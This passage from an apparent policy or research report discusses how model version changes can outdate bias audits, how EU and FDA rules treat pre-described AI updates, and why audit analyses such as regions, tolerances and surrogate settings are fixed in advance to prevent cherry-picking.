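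### When the certified model is no longer in use

A certificate covers two particular models, and a company that uses another company's model may not know when that model changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to decide how much to invest in a startup, keeping the pitch the same and varying the founder's name and university. The audit covered four models in September 2025. A year later, providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used to access it.

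The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. When Facchini sent it identical prompts, it still favored founders from elite universities, but the effect was only about four-fifths as large, and the overall pattern of bias was significantly different. Facchini can't establish what caused the change because the 2025 records do not include the model name that the provider's system returned. The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Every model favored elite universities in all 16 runs, including the models that had replaced the retired ones.

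New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they change or retire a model, and that they failed to give the promised notice in both cases that could be checked. An audit can therefore go out of date well before it expires, because the model behind the tool has changed.

Outsiders also struggle to connect published safety results to the model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, and seven published numerical safety results. Only two published a central list showing which version each general name, such as "GPT-5", currently refers to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one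 in the published evaluation. Because the study examined only disclosure, it does not show how often models changed without notice.

A certificate is more useful if it names the exact model version and comes with an archive of that version's outputs, so that users can check whether it still applies. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes rather than on fixed dates, but this depends on providers announcing their changes.

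### What European and American regulators require

Regulators in the European Union and the United States already accept some changes that a developer described in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the law's requirements, after any substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Their changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Act's annex on that documentation, also published by the Commission, calls for a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant.

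The exception may not cover a typical safety intervention. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes continued learning as a system automatically adapting how it works. A one-time retraining to block scams does not clearly fit that description. It would more likely fall under the general rule in the same recital, which calls for a new assessment when a change may affect compliance or when the system's purpose changes.

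These rules are not yet fully in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the exception unchanged but postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises manufacturers to include three things:

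1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. The methods for developing, validating and implementing them.
3. An assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the modifications in the plan without a new application for each one.

Both arrangements rely on a developer's account of what will change, so they need evidence that the update made no other changes. Usama and Qadir knew of no earlier method that could provide this evidence for language models. A leakage certificate could be part of an FDA plan's validation methods or the EU's technical documentation. Both regulators would still need evidence that the changed system is safe, which is their main concern.

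### Fixing the analysis in advance

A developer should commit to the region before seeing results. Otherwise, the developer could draw it around exactly the inputs whose decisions changed, and leakage would always be zero. Prior commitment also matters for the readable features, tree depth, sample, random seed and distance measure that an auditor chooses for a surrogate diff, because each choice can change the result. Without it, someone could fit many surrogates and publish only the one that makes the intervention look best.

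Honest auditors can mislead themselves in the same way. Four tree depths and five samples give 20 possible analyses. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Analyses of the same two models overlap, so the real figure would probably be lower, but still well above 5%. Ceross and Zhu's results show that even choosing between two textbook intervals can determine whether an audit declares an improvement.

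A plan should also state the tolerance, the important subgroups, the number of refits and control models, and the stopping rule. Omitting one of these can increase the number of samples needed. Usama and Qadir's published hashes, for example, recorded the regions but not the tolerances. They had four tolerances and four versions of each update to choose from, so they divided the permitted error rate by 16 when they applied the betting test. The wealth then had to reach 320 instead of 20, which takes about twice as many samples for an update with no leakage.

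The data for the final test must also be new to the developer. If a company compares several retrained models on one set of posts and picks the one that leaks least, that model's low score may be partly due to luck with those posts. The company can test the chosen model on fresh traffic or apply a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of candidates.

Auditors can still explore the results freely after the planned analysis, as long as they test any hypothesis they draw from a surrogate tree on posts that weren't used to fit that tree.
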